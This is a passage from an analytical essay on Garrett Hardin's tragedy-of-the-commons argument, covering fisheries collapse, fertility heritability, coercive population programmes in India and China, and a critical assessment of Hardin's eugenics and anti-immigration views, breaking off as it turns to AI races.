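The sea offers a closer example of the ruin Hardin described. In a 2011 article on Hardin's argument, the historian T. C. Smout discussed the Firth of Forth, the estuary north of Edinburgh. The Firth once had the most important oyster beds in Scotland. They covered an area larger than Edinburgh and yielded up to 30 million oysters a year, according to Marine Scotland's *Case study* on native oysters. Boats supplied London and the Continent, as well as the local poor, who ate oysters as a cheap food.

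The fishery had collapsed by 1920, which the trade publication FiskerForum blames on over-harvesting, and surveys in 1957 found no living oysters. Some were found alive about fifty years later, but not enough to support a fishery. In *Oyster (Ostrea edulis) extirpation and ecosystem transformation in the Firth of Forth*, Thurstan, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) examined shell remains and found that the quantity and variety of molluscs, not just oysters, fell through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth. They attribute most of the harm to early trawling and dredging.

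The Forth had no enforced limit on the catch. *What Price An Oyster Bed?*, an article by the conservation charity Scotland: The Big Picture, blames "insufficient regulation" among other things. Nor did dredgers face a limit like the one winter set in Eskdale, where a man needed hay for every cow he put on the common. An oyster dredger had nothing to feed, and with buyers as far away as London he could sell far more than his neighbours would eat. Oysters are also easier to destroy than grass. They live on a reef built up from the shells of dead oysters, so a dredge can break up the bed as well as empty it. The nine herders' pasture recovers each spring and goes on feeding 90 thin animals, but a broken reef may not recover at all.

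In the Firth of Clyde, on Scotland's west coast, closing areas to trawlers helped keep the fisheries productive into the middle of the twentieth century. After trawlers were allowed back, stocks of cod and other fish that live near the seabed collapsed. The only commercial fisheries left today are for scallops and a small lobster sold as scampi.

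## Hardin's case against conscience and for coerced birth control

The oyster dredgers of the Forth could have left some beds alone for whoever fished there next. Hardin thought it useless to ask people for such restraint, and he was thinking mainly of parents, though many of his allies were asking for it. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich founded Zero Population Growth to promote voluntary birth control and sterilisation, and by Locher's account it had almost 33,000 members two years later. Hardin expected such campaigns to fail and thought their appeals were bad for anyone who listened.

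### How restraint could die out

Hardin took his argument that restraint would die out from Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, who had made it at the centenary of *On the Origin of Species* in 1959. Some people respond more readily than others to a plea for smaller families. Those who ignore it have more children, and if the children take after their parents, the next generation will contain more people who ignore such pleas. Darwin gave the two types mock-Latin names and suggested that *Homo progenitivus* would eventually replace *Homo contracipiens*. Hardin put the argument under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating". He meant it to cover any appeal to people who are exploiting a commons, such as parents or fishermen, and by extension it covers appeals to AI companies.

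Hardin's argument needs some form of inheritance, but he pointed out that it works equally well if children learn their attitudes at home rather than inherit them genetically. If attitudes weren't passed on in either way, he asked, what would be the point of education? But education also weakens his argument, because children learn from schools, friends and television too, and a child from a large family can learn to want a small one.

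Suppose one person in a hundred has two children and the other 99 have one each. For simplicity, each child has a single parent, so one child per person keeps the population steady. If every child has as many children as its parent did, the larger families' line doubles each generation while the rest stay at 99. After six generations the line has 64 members, and after seven it has 128 and is a majority.

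If half of the children from larger families adopt the general norm instead, each member of the line still has two children, but only one of them carries on the habit. The line therefore stays at one member per generation.

| Children of larger families who copy their parents | Larger families' share after seven generations | Share in the long run |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 56% | nearly everyone |
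| 80% | 19% | 60% |
| 60% | 3% | 20% |
| 50% | just under 1% | falls towards zero |

Restraint dies out only in the top row. With any leakage, some children of the larger families keep joining the rest of the population and having small families. The process is also slow. Seven generations of thirty years take 210 years, and Darwin himself thought it might take hundreds of generations.

Hardin could reply that the middle rows are bad enough. When 60 per cent of the children copy their parents, the line multiplies by 1.2 each generation, and in the long run so does the whole population, although four people in five still have only one child. Conscience can therefore fail to stop population growth even if it doesn't die out. But the example assumes that everyone else has exactly enough children to replace themselves, and in much of the world they now have fewer.

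### Whether family size runs in families

Before people used birth control, the size of parents' families was almost unrelated to the size of their children's. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, cites a correlation of 0.02 among 10,931 English mothers and daughters from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. A link appeared once couples could choose how many children to have. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, give a usual range of 0.10 to 0.20 since the late nineteenth century. *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?*, which uses Swedish population registers, puts the correlation at about 0.10.

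These links are weak. A correlation of 0.15 means parents' family size accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in their children's. Murphy found that people in 46 populations across 28 countries had about 4 per cent more children for each extra sibling. The link was positive nearly everywhere, but it had stopped getting stronger.

The effect of a weak link can still add up over generations. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) tried to calculate by how much. The United Nations assumes in its projections that once a country's fertility has fallen below replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how a herd will change when some animals leave more offspring than others.

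The equation depends on the difference between the average number of children per family and the average number in the family a child comes from. The second average is larger because it counts a family with five children five times and a childless couple not at all. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as Collins and Page assume, it is larger by exactly one. Where women have two children on average, the average child comes from a family with three.

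How much of that extra child reaches the next generation depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences explain. Studies of twins and families mostly put the heritability of family size between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. Their model therefore adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation, whatever the starting level. The model projects 2.46 children per woman in Europe by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method.

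For the world, they projected 2.21 children per woman in 2095–2100 instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. They put the chance that the population would stop growing this century at less than 5 per cent. They also warned against hoping that it would settle at a sustainable level by itself, which is close to Hardin's conclusion.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, replied that this model makes fertility rise continually in countries where families are already small, whereas fertility in developed countries had not done so over the previous half-century. Europe's fertility was about 1.6 in the early 2010s, where the projection begins, and about 1.4 in the UN's 2024 estimates. Collins and Page had already written that new ways of living could delay or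 cancel the rise, as paid work for women and better contraception may have done in the past. That caveat is fair, but it weakens their projection considerably, because new ways of living keep appearing.

Arenberg and colleagues also gave the rule behind the worked example. If all children of the low-fertility group stay in it, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever its family size, multiplied by the share of its children who stay in the group, is less than one. They then let children switch in both directions. In their example, women in the larger families have 1.2 daughters on average and women in the smaller ones have 0.33. Eighty per cent of the first group's daughters and 75 per cent of the second group's follow their mothers. Mothers and daughters in this population resemble each other closely, yet it shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation. It would grow, however, if women in the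 larger families had 1.25 daughters instead of 1.2.

Their better evidence is that large families are getting smaller. They compared the number of children women had borne by the age of 30 in 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. Between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s, the number fell in 46 of the countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and the number fell in all 16. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

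Inheritance seems to have some effect on fertility, as Hardin argued, but stronger forces have outweighed it for as long as anyone has measured it. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, found in data from 40 developing countries that the resemblance between generations breaks down when fertility starts to fall and strengthens later. According to the working-paper version, *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, it then counteracts the decline as fertility nears replacement level. But Arenberg and colleagues cite Vogl's estimate that the effect on overall fertility has been small.

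### The double bind

Hardin's psychological argument doesn't depend on effects across generations. He imagined a man who is asked, in the name of conscience, to stop exploiting a commons, and who hears two messages. The intended message is that people will openly condemn him as irresponsible if he refuses. The unintended one is that if he agrees, they will secretly think him a simpleton for standing aside while everyone else exploits the commons. Hardin called this a "double bind", the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for a situation in which someone receives contradictory messages and is in the wrong whichever he obeys.

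Bateson had proposed that double binds help to cause schizophrenia. Hardin found this plausible and claimed that double binds always endanger a person's mental health. Psychiatrists have since largely abandoned Bateson's theory, but Hardin's observation about the simpleton does not depend on it, because people do resent making a sacrifice that others exploit.

But the second message applies only if the man expects the others to carry on. If he can see that most of them have already stopped, complying doesn't make him a simpleton. A farmer in Törbel who kept his herd within the limit could see his neighbours' cows on the alp every Sunday. Hardin accepted in 1991 that shame can restrain people in groups of up to about 150. So the double bind is a much stronger argument against asking people to act alone than against asking them to do their part in something others are visibly doing.

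Hardin's later entry for Econlib makes a better argument against relying on conscience. In a commons full of angels, he writes, a single "nonangel" gains an advantage by taking more than his share. Some of the angels then notice that they are losing out and start taking more too. This argument doesn't depend on heredity or mental illness, and the process it describes can happen within months. It does require the angels to be losing something they can see. A couple with two children may well resent neighbours who overfish the local lake, but they are unlikely to have a third child because the neighbours have four.

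### From parking meters to parenthood

Hardin wanted to replace appeals to conscience with rules. He disliked the word "responsibility" when no penalty backed it, and said that people who used it that way were trying to get something for nothing. His alternative, "mutual coercion", ranges from laws that forbid an act, such as bank robbery, to parking meters and fines, which allow drivers to stay longer but make it more expensive. Hardin remarked that an advertising man might call the latter persuasion, but he preferred the candour of "coercion". He also gave the example of taxes, which nobody enjoys but most people accept because voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience.

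Hardin's proposal doesn't rely on voters to act from conscience. The nine herders in the earlier example could vote for a binding limit of six animals each out of pure self-interest, since all would gain.

Parenthood is a harder case than parking. Hardin objected to the UN's position that the choice of family size belongs to the family, because he thought it disastrous to combine a freedom to breed with an equal right of every child to a share of the commons. He also wanted Planned Parenthood, the American birth-control organisation of which he was an active member, to give up the same ideal. A motorist who dislikes the meter can pay or park somewhere else, but the word "coercion" doesn't specify what happens to a couple who have a child they were not supposed to have. It covers both a tax on third children and a forced operation. By calling them all coercion, Hardin used the parking meter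 to support measures that are nothing like it.

Hardin later became a little more specific. Locher lists three editorials that Hardin wrote for *Science* in 1970 and 1971. In "Parenthood: Right or Privilege?" (July 1970), Hardin argued that population control is impossible if parenthood is a right, and he named sterilisation as an acceptable technique that was already available. "Nobody Ever Dies of Overpopulation" (February 1971) was about the cyclone that had just killed several hundred thousand people in East Bengal. Hardin blamed their deaths on the crowding that had driven them to live on land barely above sea level. The third editorial, "The Survival of Nations and Civilization" (June 1971), was about the rights of nations over their territory. In his book *Exploring New Ethics for Survival* (1972), he again offered a choice between private property and public control.

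Hardin's most definite proposal was a market in birth permits for the United States, which he borrowed from the economist Kenneth Boulding. In Boulding's 1964 scheme, every young woman would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady, divisible into tenths. A woman who wanted a third child could buy the missing tenths from someone who wanted fewer. Like a stint that can be sold, the certificates limit the total while leaving each family some choice, though the poor are least able to afford more. The limit holds only if the state does something about births without a permit, and trading permits doesn't settle how it should. Later still, Hardin put more emphasis on taxes.

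According to Locher, Hardin favoured authoritarian state policies for India and China. Such policies omit the requirement that a majority of the people affected agree, which was the part of his formula that made it respectable.

### Crowe's objection

The political scientist Beryl Crowe answered Hardin in *Science* less than a year after the essay appeared. Hardin had said that some problems have no technical solution and had left them to politics. In *The Tragedy of the Common Revisited*, Crowe (1969) replied that many of these problems have no political solution either. Hardin, Crowe argued, was assuming that people share a standard for weighing things as different as wilderness and factories, that they can agree on coercion, that the coercion will work, and that the officials who run the system will protect the commons.

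Crowe doubted all of it. In Crowe's account, Americans had been able to compromise while they believed they differed only over interests. They then learned from television that they differed over values, and people regard compromise over values as betrayal. Crowe also argued that the state could not rely on force without shared values. Citing Algeria and Vietnam, Crowe estimated that a modern state cannot sustain coercion against the active resistance of about 10 per cent of its people unless it is willing to commit genocide.

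The officials were no more dependable. In the typical case Crowe described, a public outcry leads to a new agency, and then the public loses interest. Organised groups that want to exploit the commons stay interested and gradually turn the agency to their purposes, until it recruits its staff from the industry it regulates. The federal rangelands in Hardin's essay fit this pattern.

The figure of 10 per cent looks like a guess, and Crowe's picture of an increasingly divided country partly reflects the mood of 1969. American governments did pass major laws against pollution soon afterwards. But the general point still holds, especially for births. Eskdale's court could fine a man a few shillings for his extra sheep because he and the jurors agreed on what a common was for. People had no such agreement about having children, least of all where a religion forbade contraception.

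Hardin didn't have much of an answer. He conceded in 1977 that giving administrators wide powers raises the old problem of who will watch the watchmen, and that "it has no easy solutions". He speculated that people had long avoided the subject of the commons because they sensed this difficulty. He did reprint Crowe's article that year in *Managing the Commons*, a collection he edited.

### World fertility since 1968

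Hardin wrote in his essay that no prosperous population had a growth rate of zero, or had had one for some time, and took this as proof that no people had found its best size by instinct. By the UN's 2024 estimates, 63 countries and territories, including Japan, Italy and Germany, had already passed their peak population.

Fertility has also fallen worldwide, from 5.0 children per woman in 1960 to 2.4 in 2016, according to *The World Population Will Probably Stabilize in Several Decades* (Oliver and Oliver, 2019). The rate was still close to five in 1968, when Hardin's paper was published.

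| | 1968 | 2024 (UN estimates) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Children per woman | about 5 | about 2.2 |
| Population growth per year | about 2% | about 0.9% |
| World population | about 3.5 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| People added per year | about 70 million | about 70 million |

The UN expected the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that demographers generally expect it to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today, and that it may then fall quickly.

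The bottom row is the best evidence for Hardin's side. The growth rate has fallen by more than half, but the population has more than doubled, so it grows by as many people each year as before. Judge et al. (2024) put the average at around 80 million a year since 1975 and describe the strain on the earth's resources as unbearable. O'Sullivan (2023) adds that most projections have underestimated growth, and that the historical record gives little support to the usual belief that rising incomes, city life and education bring fertility down. If so, forecasters should be less confident that the decline will continue. A falling birth rate also can't show that the earth will comfortably support ten billion people. But birth rates did fall without coercion, which Hardin claimed would not happen.

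China is the obvious exception, but most of the decline happened elsewhere. China had a little over a fifth of the world's people in 1968 and about a sixth in 2024, and its fertility fell from about six children per woman to about one. Weighting by population, fertility in the rest of the world must have fallen from roughly four and a half to two and a half. Most of the decline was in countries that never limited family size by law. Brazil went from more than five children per woman to about 1.6, and Thailand from nearly six to about 1.2. South Korea, one of Davis's examples, now has a fertility rate of 0.75, according to Reason, although abortion was a crime there for decades.

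Few of these parents were answering an appeal to conscience, so Hardin's argument against such appeals did not apply to them. Hardin assumed that parents would always gain by having another child, as his herdsman gains by adding another animal. If a third child would require more than its parents want to give up, they stop at two without considering the rest of humanity.

### Compulsion in India and China

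India had run a family-planning programme since 1952, and in the 1960s it set targets and paid people to accept sterilisation. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents. Her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his causes. States competed to exceed their quotas. Officials lost pay if they failed to bring in enough people. Some authorities withheld licences, housing or other benefits from men with several children who refused the operation, and in some places the police rounded men up.

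The official count of sterilisations rose from about 2.7 million in the year ending March 1976 to about 8.3 million in the following year. A government inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations. Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost badly, partly because of anger over the campaign. In the next year, the number of sterilisations fell below one million.

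This was close to what Crowe had predicted. Officials whose pay depended on a target had an interest in filling the quota with whoever could least resist. When the people affected were finally able to vote, they threw out the government responsible for the coercion. India's fertility was still nearly five children per woman at the end of the 1970s. It has since fallen to about two, and almost all of the decline came after the emergency ended.

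China's programme was larger and lasted far longer. In the early 1970s its government began campaigning for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, often with heavy pressure from local officials. Fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979. Only after this decline did the government introduce the one-child policy, in 1979 and 1980. People who broke it faced fines, loss of jobs and forced operations, though many rural families could have a second child. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. The government replaced the policy with a two-child limit at the start of 2016.

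Most of the fall came before the one-child policy, although not before official pressure. In *After the Spike* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso compare China between 1980 and 2015 with countries that had no such policy. *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* describes the comparison as part of their evidence that state coercion does little to change a whole population's fertility. Reason's review of the book reports no discernible difference in how fast fertility fell. Such a comparison can't show what would have happened in China without the policy, and the result depends on which countries are chosen. But if the policy had still been preventing many births, the number of births should have risen and stayed higher after the government relaxed it. Births did rise in 2016, the first year of the two-child limit, from about 16.6 million to about 17.9 million, but they then fell sharply, and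 fertility dropped to about one child per woman.

Hardin doesn't seem to have directly influenced either programme. Banner describes the essay as an argument for population control "along the lines of" the one-child policy, but doesn't claim that it influenced the policy. Locher documents that Hardin favoured authoritarian measures in both countries, but not that anyone in either government was listening. India's targets and payments predated the essay. The closest connection to China is indirect. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the one-child policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European population models in the late 1970s, when the Club of Rome's ideas had made such models fashionable. Writers around the Club had also taken up Hardin's essay, so Hardin and Song drew on some of the same fears, but this isn't evidence that Song had read Hardin.

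## Eugenics, immigration and lifeboat ethics

Hardin cared about who had children as well as how many they had. Long before he wrote about the pasture, he supported eugenics, the programme of changing a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. In 1974 he extended the pasture argument to food aid and immigration, and by the 1990s he was calling a multiethnic society "insanity". Some critics treat this record as a reason to discard the 1968 essay.

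### Eugenics, 1950 to 1974

In his 1950 textbook, *Biology: Its Human Implications*, Hardin argued that intelligence is hereditary and that the least able people have the most children, so average intelligence will fall. Locher reports that Hardin openly supported sterilising the "feeble minded", a term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities, and looked for incentives for the best-educated people to have larger families. *Garrett Hardin*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation that monitors extremists, quotes Hardin's view in the textbook that sterilising all such people posed "little danger of society's being deprived of something valuable".

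Hardin was defending an existing practice, since California, where he taught, continued its sterilisation programme into the 1960s. He also regarded welfare and progressive taxation as a kind of eugenics in reverse, because he thought they supported people who were naturally inferior.

Eugenics lost much of its influence in the United States after the Second World War, but Hardin continued to support it. He was a member of the American Eugenics Society by 1956 and one of its directors from 1971 to 1974, after the 1968 essay had made him famous.

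These beliefs were another reason Hardin distrusted voluntary birth control. Locher, citing a 1992 interview, explains that Hardin expected campaigns such as Zero Population Growth to persuade only educated people and so damage the country's genetic heritage. Locher thinks this is why Hardin had four children despite worrying so much about overpopulation.

### The lifeboat argument, step by step

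Hardin presented his case against helping the poor in *Lifeboat Ethics*, published in *Psychology Today* in September 1974. A longer version for biologists, *Living on a lifeboat*, came out in *BioScience* that October. In both, he attacks the popular image of the earth as a spaceship whose passengers share everything. He objects that a spaceship has a captain, whereas nobody controls births for the whole earth. He therefore compares each rich country to a lifeboat, with the world's poor swimming around it.

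Hardin's lifeboat carries 50 people and has room for ten more, and 100 swimmers want to come aboard. If the passengers take everyone, the boat sinks. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to decide which ten. Hardin would take nobody. He grants that this is unjust, and tells any passenger who feels guilty to give up his seat. He argues that the swimmer who takes it will feel no guilt, since otherwise he wouldn't have climbed in. The boat therefore loses its conscientious passengers, much as the population loses its conscientious members in the 1968 essay.

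Hardin then adds population growth. The United States had 210 million people in 1973 and was growing by 0.8 per cent a year. He compares it with seven poorer countries, including Pakistan, the Philippines and Colombia, which he treats as having the same combined population but growing by 3.3 per cent a year. At these rates, after 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3.5 billion people in the other seven countries, so each American would be sharing with more than eight of them.

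Hardin next criticizes a proposed world food bank, where countries would deposit grain when they could and withdraw it when they needed it. He calls this a commons in disguise. He expects that some countries would always deposit and others would always withdraw, which would leave "slovenly rulers" with no reason to store grain in good years.

Hardin also argues that the food bank would work as a ratchet. Without aid, a population that outgrows its food supply falls after a bad harvest, then starts growing again. Aid prevents the fall, so the next bad harvest strikes a larger population, which needs more aid, until the system collapses. Hardin admits that the cycle without aid involves great suffering, but he considers it normal for a country that doesn't control its population. He writes that every life saved in a poor country this year "diminishes the quality of life for subsequent generations".

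Immigration brings people to the food instead of sending food to them. Hardin puts legal immigration at 400,000 a year and guesses at another 600,000 illegal entries, which together would make up 37 per cent of American population growth. To keep prejudice out of the argument, he assumes that immigrants and natives are "of exactly equal quality". Some prejudice remains in the *Psychology Today* version, which warns some paragraphs earlier that under a food bank "the less provident and less able will multiply at the expense of the abler". That sentence is missing from the *BioScience* version.

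Hardin anticipates the objection that nearly all Americans descend from immigrants. He even calls non-Indian Americans "the descendants of thieves" and says he can find no logical answer to the proposal that they give the land back. He rejects it anyway, because they would have nowhere to go, and compares his position to a statute of limitations. He would also admit some refugees, provided the country cut its births by the same number the following year. Since that cut would fall on people who wanted children, he suggests restricting who may vote on immigration.

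### Whether food aid leads to worse famines

The lifeboat is a poor model of a country. Its seats are fixed and its passengers produce nothing, whereas Hardin himself noted in 1977 that farm productivity had risen more than tenfold since Malthus's time. If the United States of 1973 had had the same ratio of capacity to passengers as the boat, it would have had room for about 250 million people. It now has about 340 million, who are on average much richer. Hardin would probably have replied that they are living on "capital", his term for stored oil, and that their safety margin is gone.

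Critics also objected to his treatment of the poor. In *Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift* (1976), the ecologist John Vandermeer accused him of using pseudoscientific ecology to justify existing policy, and reported that Hardin's name had appeared on placards at demonstrations in India. Mandle, a philosopher who was teaching the article, points out in a blog post, *Lifeboat Ethics* (2004), that Hardin calls blame irrelevant and then immediately complains of "slovenly rulers". The adjective does assign blame, but Hardin's point about incentives doesn't depend on it. It is harder to justify letting people starve because of their rulers' grain policy when they had no say in it.

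The economist Amartya Sen gave the main reply to the idea that famine comes from too many people and too little food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they lose their means of getting food, which can happen even when there is enough of it. These means, which he called "entitlements", include what people can grow and what their wages can buy. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed around three million people. By Sen's figures, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers could no longer afford it.

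Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, the year of Hardin's lifeboat essays, although Sen found that more food was available per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had put labourers out of work just as rice prices rose sharply. Other scholars dispute Sen's figures for the 1943 Bengal famine, partly because disease may have destroyed more of the rice crop than the official estimates allowed. Sen accepted that a shortage can cause famine, but he showed that the amount of food per person is a poor predictor of one, and that governments can often prevent famine by giving people work. During a severe drought in the early 1970s, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed millions on public works and avoided a large famine.

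Hardin could accept all of this and still defend the ratchet, because Sen explains who starves in a particular year, while Hardin claims that saving them leads to a bigger disaster later. Events after 1974 are better evidence on that claim. Hardin feared that India's population would double from 600 million to 1.2 billion by 2001. It reached 1.2 billion about ten years later than that, but the grain harvest grew faster than the population and the catastrophe didn't come. By the UN's 2024 estimates, the seven countries in his example have about 575 million people, roughly half as many as growth of 3.3 per cent a year would have produced.

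The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, fits Hardin's argument better. His 1977 essay reprints a report by Nicholas Wade on the famine there, which killed about 100,000 people in 1973. Western medicine had helped the population grow, and foreign donors had drilled deep wells that let the nomads keep more cattle than the grass could feed. The herds grew from about 18 million in 1960 to 25 million in 1971, though the World Bank thought 15 million would be best. This well-meant help made the collapse worse, much as the ratchet predicts.

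But Wade also describes an earlier system in which tribal chiefs set the herds' routes and decided how long each herd could stay at a well. The nomads lost control of their range under French colonial rule. The French also introduced cotton and peanuts for export, which took the best farmland and pushed food crops onto poorer soil. Outsiders had disrupted a managed commons, and withholding grain from the nomads would not have restored it.

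Hardin made a stronger point about who gained from American food aid. The Food for Peace programme spent $7.9 billion between 1960 and 1970, and he listed the farmers, railways and shipping lines that profited while its defenders talked only of charity. Those profits are a good reason to give aid differently, for instance as cash or as grain bought near the recipients, but a weak reason to refuse it.

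### From numbers to ethnicity

Hardin acted on the lifeboat argument. He joined the Environmental Fund, which campaigned against food aid, and a CV published by The Garrett Hardin Society lists him as the fund's chief executive and board chairman in 1979. He later held leadership posts in the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which the activist John Tanton founded in 1978 to campaign for closed borders. Locher says Hardin held these posts from about 1984 to 1996 and again in the early 2000s. In 1995 FAIR published Hardin's *The Immigration Dilemma: Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons*. *The Social Contract*, a magazine Tanton founded, reprinted the 1968 essay in 2001.

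Hardin's 1974 argument was only about the number of immigrants, but the Southern Poverty Law Center quotes later statements in which he treated ethnicity itself as the problem. In 1990 he told Californians for Population Stabilization, a group he co-founded, that peace was possible "if we segregate by nations". In 1991 he wrote that diversity "is the opposite of unity", which a nation needs to survive. In another article that year, he recalled that American immigration policy had once favoured northern Europeans, and complained that "popular anthropology" had then taught people to regard all cultures as equally good. In 1997 he called the idea of a multiethnic society "a disaster" and gave this as his reason for restricting immigration. The assumption of "exactly equal quality" can't support that conclusion, because he was objecting to who the immigrants were, however few came.

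In December 1994 Hardin and 51 others signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal*. It appeared during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class that also discussed race. The statement put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and that of black Americans at about 85. It said there was no definitive explanation for the gap but that genes might play a part.

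### What critics and admirers say

The Southern Poverty Law Center lists Hardin as a white nationalist. It bases this on his later statements, the 1994 signature, his positions in anti-immigration groups, and grants from the Pioneer Fund, which it describes as a promoter of racist pseudoscience. O'Neil, a critic of the Center, told a US House committee in 2026 that the Center exaggerates hate and demonises conservatives. But the strongest evidence in the Center's profile of Hardin is his own words, which readers can judge without relying on the label.

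Some of the profile's other claims are less reliable. It says that Hardin accused certain racial groups of "overbreeding", but in the 1968 passage he asked what to do about any group that adopts overbreeding as a policy, and he named none. It also says that he wanted to restrict the vote because he feared that minorities would liberalise immigration, but the reason he gave in 1974 was that would-be parents would bear the cost.

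*The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Mildenberger, 2019) brought the charges to a much wider audience. Mildenberger, a political scientist at Hardin's old university, called him "a racist, eugenicist, nativist and Islamophobe". The charge of Islamophobia fits a passage in which Hardin interpreted an Iranian politician's remarks as a threat that Muslims would outbreed everyone else, and called this "passive genocide". Mildenberger also says that Hardin wanted the rich to throw poor people overboard. In the 1974 essays, Hardin made the different, though still harsh, argument that the rich should leave poor people in the water.

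Hardin's university has changed its view of him. Its obituary, *Renowned UCSB Bioethicist Garrett Hardin Dead at 88* (Magruder, 2003), called the 1968 essay a fundamental contribution to several fields. Twenty years later, according to Distillations, the UCSB Environmental Studies Program, where he had taught, published a statement (*Garrett Hardin*) that calls his ideas "morally repugnant". The programme keeps his page online so as not to hide his influence. It also says he supported policies to sterilise people of colour as well as disabled people, but cites no source. The textbook passages that Locher and the Southern Poverty Law Center cite concern the "feeble-minded".

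Locher finds that Hardin "almost never deals with questions of race" but thinks the 1994 signature leaves little doubt about his inegalitarian convictions. This is compatible with the harsher judgements, which rely mainly on what Hardin said in the 1990s. "White nationalist" seems a fair description of him in those years, since he wanted to separate ethnic groups by nation and regretted the end of a preference for northern Europeans. The evidence shows that he was a committed eugenicist in 1968, but not that he already held his later views about nationhood.

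*Planet Pioneer*, an admiring article in the Santa Barbara Independent, praises Hardin for publicly defending a woman's right to abortion before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1973. The article is right about this, and according to Distillations he also testified before Congress and helped women, including students at his university, travel to Mexico for abortions. *Planet Pioneer* also says he wanted people to limit their numbers "regardless of creed, color, or nationality", which is hard to reconcile with his worry about the wrong people having children.

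His reasons differed somewhat from those of his allies. He later said that he had avoided mentioning abortion's effect on population growth because people would have suspected him of being "a nasty Nazi". After the 1973 ruling he left Planned Parenthood, because it was promoting women's control over their own bodies and he wanted population control. The women he had helped still benefited. He also attacked employers who brought in migrants "to work at wretched jobs for wretched wages", and cited the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez in support of closing the border.

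### Which parts of the 1968 essay need these beliefs

| Claim in the 1968 essay | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Population cannot grow for ever in a finite world | Physical limits |
| Each herdsman gains by adding an animal | A private gain and a shared loss |
| Appeals to conscience eliminate conscience | Children who take after their parents, through genes or upbringing |
| Starvation would punish the "germ line" of parents who overbreed | Improvidence as an inherited trait |
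| A race, religion or class may overbreed to gain power | Groups that compete through their birth rates |
| Biologically fitter people should inherit more property | An inborn fitness to hold wealth and power |

The first three claims may be wrong, but a reader can accept them without believing that some people are born better than others. The last three come from Hardin's eugenics or his view of life as a struggle between groups.

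Hardin argued that a welfare state spreads the cost of large families, and added that hunger would otherwise punish the "germ line", the line of cells that carries genes from parents to children. By adding this claim, which his argument did not need, he treated having too many children as a hereditary defect that starvation would remove.

The passage about groups that overbreed "as a policy" doesn't fit the herdsman's calculation. The herdsman adds animals for his own benefit, but a couple who had extra children to strengthen their race or religion would bear much of the cost themselves, while the whole group shared the benefit. By Hardin's own reasoning, most couples would leave it to others to have the extra children.

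Hardin's remark about heirs comes in his defence of private property. He thought that people who were biologically fitter to hold property and power should inherit more, and complained that an idiot can inherit millions. He concluded that private property is unjust but better than the ruin of the commons. That conclusion doesn't depend on his biological claim, since someone who considers inheritance unjust for other reasons could also reach it.

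Hardin's beliefs do not make the herdsman's calculation wrong, because whether an extra animal harms the group more than it benefits its owner depends on the pasture. Gordon had already found the same problem in fisheries, and Locher concludes from Hardin's private papers that Hardin worked out his version independently. Mildenberger accepts that the project behind the essay "should not automatically condemn its merits", but argues that Hardin got the history of the commons wrong.

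Morton, in *Making Metaphors into Models* (2021), goes further and calls the tragedy of the commons a bad-faith argument, arguing that Hardin never cared whether people could manage resources sustainably and wanted only to justify his politics. Morton is right that Hardin tested nothing, but that objection applies whether or not Hardin was sincere, and insincerity would not make his argument wrong.

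Hardin's motives matter more where readers have to rely on his choices. He chose a pasture with no rules, blamed the welfare state for large families, and dismissed persuasion in favour of coercion. His earlier writings help to explain the last two choices. According to Locher, Hardin believed that only outside control could govern both the number of people and their "quality", and the birth permits he later proposed would have favoured the educated, whom he thought genetically superior. The 1968 essay defends coercion almost entirely as a way to limit numbers. Because he also wanted to influence who had children, readers have good reason to ask whether limiting numbers required coercion, and most of the fall in birth rates since 1968 happened without it.

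## Whether an AI race has the structure of a commons

Most writers who apply Hardin's argument to artificial intelligence use the herdsman's calculation and leave out Hardin's politics, as the economists did. An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, which may reduce safety. These writers argue that each racer, like the herdsman who adds an animal, benefits from doing something that harms everyone. They disagree about what the racers are using up.

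### What stands in for the pasture

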